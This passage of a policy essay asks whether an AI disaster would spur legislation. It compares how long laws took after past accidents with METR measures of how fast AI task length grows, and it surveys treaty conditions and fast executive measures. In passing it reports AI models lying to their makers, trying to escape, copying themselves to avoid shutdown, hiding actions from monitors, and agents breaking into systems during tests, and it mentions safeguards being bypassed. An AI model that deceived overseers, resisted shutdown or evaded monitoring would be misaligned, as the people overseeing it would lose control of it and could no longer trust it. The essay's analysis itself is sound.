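| Pandemic made with AI's help | Yes | Doubtful, since origins are hard to trace | Doubtful, since AI would also help develop vaccines |
| Cyberattack on power, water or fuel | Yes, if it lasts for days | Probably | Doubtful, since many would buy AI defences or blame a hostile state |
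| Armed robots used against a crowd | Yes | Partly, after the police and the manufacturer | Possibly, though less in wartime, when robots spare soldiers |
| Break-ins by agents during company tests | Hardly, if nobody is hurt | Yes | Some, mostly among people who follow the subject |

Two earlier cyberattacks show why disruption matters more than technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the country remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They reached its billing systems, not its pumps, but the company shut the pipeline down, and queues at petrol stations made the attack a national event.

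A pandemic would be hardest to connect to AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proof that a laboratory had made a virus would not show whether an AI model had helped. A company that hosts a model might have kept a record of the attacker's conversation with it, but the company would also have to be willing to disclose it. Nobody would have such records for a model that the attacker ran on his own computer.

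Familiarity is another obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug," partly because the tests were contrived and the researchers disagreed about what they showed. Each new case is also only slightly worse than the one before.

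Some sceptics say that even a large disaster would barely change their minds about AI risk. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked what would move them. The sceptics put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They said they would raise this to only 0.25 percent after an escalating series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 percent if independent evaluators found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. So evidence of a dangerous ability would move them more than evidence of harm. These answers were about hypothetical events, and people often misjudge how they will react.

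The public can also react strongly to an event that has little to do with the danger. According to AI Impacts, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Two of the events behind the rise were mad cow disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed no one. Supermarkets removed modified products, and national bans led to something close to a moratorium across the European Union. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this reaction a poor reading of the evidence, but it shows that people who are already uneasy may react strongly without an accurate warning. Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the July attack.

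Some campaigners argue that no disaster is necessary to open a policy window for AI, because one AI failure might kill everyone, politicians included. A politician could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting, since it would almost certainly kill somebody else. The campaigners argue that leaders who understood this difference would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. Their best example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

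That example shows that leaders can take a theoretical danger seriously, but also that they may conclude they must develop the technology first. The United States responded to the theory by building the bomb, and the Soviet Union followed. Both professed to want disarmament after 1945 but could not agree on terms. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in August 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a near miss that had frightened both governments. Senator Ernst's warning about China in the September hearing followed the same logic of developing the technology first.

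The argument also depends on leaders believing in the danger, but President Trump was calling it a hoax in the same month. Still, the senators' talks in September were reportedly prompted more by a researcher's resignation than by any harm, so the campaigners are right that a disaster isn't the only way to get attention.

People seem to need some idea of what an event means before it can alarm them. In the August 2026 focus groups, for example, the attack on Hugging Face mostly alarmed people after someone had explained it. If that is typical, the attack's effect on opinion depended less on its severity than on how many people heard the explanation.

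### Whether the remedy would fit

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They see some hope in this, since politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster in the same way. On their account, as on Kingdon's, the remedy adopted depends on who has already prepared one.

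But preparation may not be enough. Before COVID-19, biosecurity experts had long warned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few laboratories do it, so restricting it would have imposed little burden. Millions of people then died in a pandemic that some scientists thought might have begun in a laboratory. By August 2025, according to the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, the United States was inclined to stop funding such research, but governments had agreed on almost no international limits. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the pandemic made the problem harder to solve by turning a technical question into a partisan one.

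Something similar may be happening with AI. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bill that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. New data centres will need a plan to pay for the extra electricity they use or build their own supply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which senators introduced in September and advanced by 73 votes to 25 a week after the elections.

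If so, Congress took less than three months to pass a law touching on AI. The law dealt with electricity bills, which voters had complained about, and it will probably make it easier to build the computing capacity that AI developers want. It is only indirect evidence, because it wasn't a response to the break-ins. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

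Even after an AI disaster, nobody may know what to require. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a ground rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and six of NASA's seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which respond to a misbehaving model by retraining it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If they are right, Congress would have no equivalent of the collision-avoidance device that was ready when two aircraft collided over Cerritos.

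This is a good argument against expecting a law that orders a specific repair, but a weaker one against expecting other kinds of law. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had a repair, and duties to report incidents, admit outside testers or keep a means of shutting a system down don't depend on knowing why a model failed. One current proposal also addresses the larger danger. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

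Whether such a law would be enough depends on how great the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If they are right about the danger, audits would not be enough, however quickly Congress required them. If the danger is more manageable, a halt would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. Policy windows favour remedies that are cheap and ready, and a halt is expensive, so a window is more likely to produce audits however great the danger is.

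### What an AI treaty would need

A halt in one country would do little if others carried on, so the strictest remedies need an international agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared several crises and found five conditions that made an agreement more likely: an existing body that can bring governments together and draft a text, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests roughly agree, and a remedy that is ready.

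| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone hole, 1985 | COVID-19 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body able to draft a treaty | The IAEA | The UN Environment Programme | The World Health Organization | None with similar experts and standing |
| Clear cause | Yes, one reactor | Yes, chemicals known as CFCs | Disputed | Clear for the July break-ins, perhaps not for other harms |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little so far |
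| Interests agree | Mostly | Yes, once industry had substitutes | Partly | Weak, because of American and Chinese rivalry |
| Ready remedy | Draft guidelines | A negotiating framework and new chemicals | Partly | Many national drafts, no agreed limits |
| Result | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | Agreement after more than three years of talks | None |

The ozone case best shows what preparation means. In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The industry held off regulation for about ten years. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, DuPont, a leading producer, had substitutes it could sell at a profit, and it came to support a treaty. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the hole was reported and thirteen years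 after the warning. The treaty began with modest cuts that governments could tighten, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later gained a fund for poorer countries.

COVID-19 shows that an international body and a shared disaster may not be enough to produce a strong agreement quickly. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the United States did not join, and negotiators postponed agreeing on the terms for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. Disputes over where the virus came from made cooperation harder. By contrast, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments needed only two years to strengthen the International Health Regulations, which already existed.

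The five conditions are reasonable, but they come from a handful of famous cases, and almost any list could be made to fit so few. The Option Space says that the conditions overlap and depend on political circumstances, and presents them as a rough guide.

Judging by the response to Chernobyl, the easiest AI agreement to reach would be a promise among governments to warn one another of accidents, like the notification convention that followed the disaster. It would cost companies almost nothing, and governments could probably agree on it within months if a suitable body existed. Limits on training the most powerful models would be more like the rules on reactor safety, which took eight years after Chernobyl and left each country to decide what to do.

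A group of willing governments can move faster without an existing body. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines took 14 months from the start of a special fast-track negotiation. But the United States, China and Russia stayed out of it, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

### How long laws take

The table below shows how delays varied across the accidents and AI incidents described earlier. The enactment lag is the time from the event to the passing of the law, and the last column adds the wait before a main duty applied.

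| Event | Law or agreement | Enactment lag | Further delay before a main duty applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | German phase-out of reactors | Under 5 months | None for the eight oldest, already shut |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two IAEA conventions | 5 months | 1 month for notification |
| Cerritos collision, 1986 | Collision-avoidance mandate | 16 months | 6 years |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | Nearly 17 months | Up to 24 years for double hulls |
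| Colgan Air crash, 2009 | Airline safety act | Nearly 18 months | 3 years for pilots' hours |
| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Aircraft certification act | 21 months | 2 years for the cockpit rule, which Congress then lifted |
| Bhopal, 1984 | US right-to-know act | 22 months | About 20 months for public emissions reports |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Federal Aviation Act | Nearly 26 months | 4 months |
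| Seveso, 1976 | European directive | About 71 months | 18 months |
| Fake nudes at a Texas school, 2023 | Take It Down Act | 19 months | 1 year for platforms' removal duty |
| First chatbot death, 2024 | California chatbot law | Nearly 20 months | Under 3 months |
| Grok images, 2026 | European ban | About 7 months | 4 months |

The quickest laws took about five months, the typical American ones took 16 to 26, and the law that followed Seveso took about 71. Legislators have occasionally been faster, as after September 11, but that was an attack on the country. The table also leaves out accidents that produced no law, such as Deepwater Horizon, so it overstates how quickly legislatures act.

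The delay in the last column is easy to overlook and often longer than the one before it, because legislators usually give companies time to install required equipment or change how they work.

AI laws differ a lot in how soon they apply after passing. California's SB 53 and its chatbot law both applied within about three months of the governor's signature. New York's law on advanced models, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. The European AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply two years later. This summer's amendments moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the last of these duties will apply four years after the act came into force and more than seven after the Commission proposed it. Colorado legislators postponed their 2024 law on automated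 decisions before it took effect.

Some of these delays are reasonable, because standards take time to write. But a long delay gives opponents time to weaken the law before anyone has to obey it, as happened with safety rules for the chemical industry. Laws that require companies to publish documents seem to take effect sooner than laws that require them to redesign a product.

### How far AI could move in that time

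METR measures progress by an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If this length doubles every D months and a law takes L months, then during the wait it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Four months has been a common estimate of the doubling time. At that rate, a law that took five months to pass would follow growth by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. If it took seventeen months, about the lag after the *Exxon Valdez*, the factor would be 2^(17/4), or about 19.

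Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 26-fold in 17 months. If it instead doubled every four months from a starting point of one week, models would handle tasks of about two and a half weeks when the fast law passed and 19 weeks when the slower one did.

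| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 31 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 17 months | 19 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 26 months | 91 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 29 months (17 plus a year before it applies) | 150 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 71 months | 220,000 | 60 | 4.9 |

The 31-month column represents forecasts that put advanced AI decades away. Some experts don't expect AI to outperform professionals at most intellectual work until around 2050. Suppose, as an arbitrary marker, that such AI could complete a task that would take one person ten years. Ten years is about 500 times as long as a week, a difference of nine doublings. If those doublings were spread over the 23 years to 2050, each would take about 31 months. At four months each, they would take three years.

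The largest factor in the table, 220,000, would mean tasks that take one person more than 4,000 years. That figure is not a forecast, because trends like this eventually slow down or stop being meaningful.

There is a dispute about which column is closest to the truth. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In its latest tests, METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longer tasks, and models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

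In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the usual charts badly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle. He uses companies' own records of the work their staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds that the models handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the benchmarks give figures 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

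That gap by itself doesn't change the factors in the table, which depend on how fast the length grows, not on where it starts. It does affect how much time is left, since a length that doubles every four months takes about 20 months to grow 33-fold. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's data suggest faster growth in task length at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours in October. The agents thus succeeded more often on tasks twice as long after seven months, which implies a doubling time of less than seven months at that success rate. This is a rough inference from one company's figures, since researchers may have changed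 which tasks they hand over. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about fivefold over a 17-month lag.

Both findings can be true if agents learn to do a long task occasionally well before they can do it reliably. Which finding matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs reliability, but an attacker, or an agent trying to break into a computer system, can often fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

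The doubling time may also change while a legislature is debating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals, and other researchers attribute much of the speed-up to higher spending. Outsiders can't easily judge, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

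If AI's contribution to research halved the doubling time to two months, a 17-month lag would allow about 360-fold growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If the extrapolation holds, a law on the typical American timetable would come too late even if a disaster happened tomorrow, and a law passed in five months would have to take effect almost immediately.

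These factors are better understood as measuring how much the systems a law governs will differ from the ones that caused the alarm, not how much more dangerous they will be. A model that can do a month's work isn't necessarily four times as dangerous as one that can do a week's. It may be no more dangerous, or it may be far more dangerous because it has crossed some threshold, such as being able to hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

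That difference matters less for a duty to report serious incidents, which applies to later models too, than for a rule written around a particular flaw, which goes out of date quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that legislators provide for updating the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and for replacing the measure itself if it stops working. For example, the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in training costs would exclude a dangerous model if the cost of training it had fallen below that amount.

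Even if AI progresses slowly, a policy window could open too late, because the time to act runs only from the incident to the point of no return. If advanced AI arrived in 2050, an incident in 2049 would leave little time. An incident now would leave enough time even for a response as slow as the one after Bhopal, when the US took 14 years to bring chemical plants fully under prevention rules. The greater risk would then be that the law doesn't last, since several governments would have the chance to repeal it.

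### Orders, groundings and other fast measures

Governments can act much sooner when a law already gives them the power. On June 12, 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the researchers' demonstration had revealed only minor weaknesses, comparable to those in other models.

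Two weeks later the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

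| Measure | How soon after the event | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | Within 3 days of the second crash | Lifted after 20 months, when the FAA had approved repairs |
| German reactor moratorium | 3 days after the tsunami | Law confirmed the closures; a court later found one order unlawful |
| Executive order after the explosion at West, Texas | Under 4 months | Led to rules that took over three years, most of which never applied |
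| Export-control order on two AI models | Models off almost at once | Lifted after 18 days, on conditions |
| OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | Days to weeks | The company decides when to resume |

The export-control order was the closest AI has come to a grounding, but its legal basis covers who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe to build. The order probably would not have stopped the July attack, which came from an unreleased model that an American company was testing. Critics also disliked that it left the decision with one department. Sam Altman accepted the case for testing but objected to the government "picking the customers."

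Presidents can issue and rescind executive orders quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to Mills, Trump's own order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. A president who wanted to respond to a disaster could replace that order within a day. Trump has shown little wish to do so, although his administration did act against Anthropic's models when officials saw a threat to national security.

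Before the next incident, Congress could pass a law that lets officials act within days, which would combine speed with durability. The AI Kill Switch Act would do something like this, though as written it would not cover every kind of failure. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. If nothing passes until a new president takes office in January 2029, the lag from the July attack will be 30 months. In that time, task length will have grown about 180-fold if it doubles every four months, or nearly sixfold if it doubles every twelve.

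In the meantime, other institutions can act. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies may decline until January, when Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. State laws can take effect within months, and California's apply to most of the leading American developers because they are based there.
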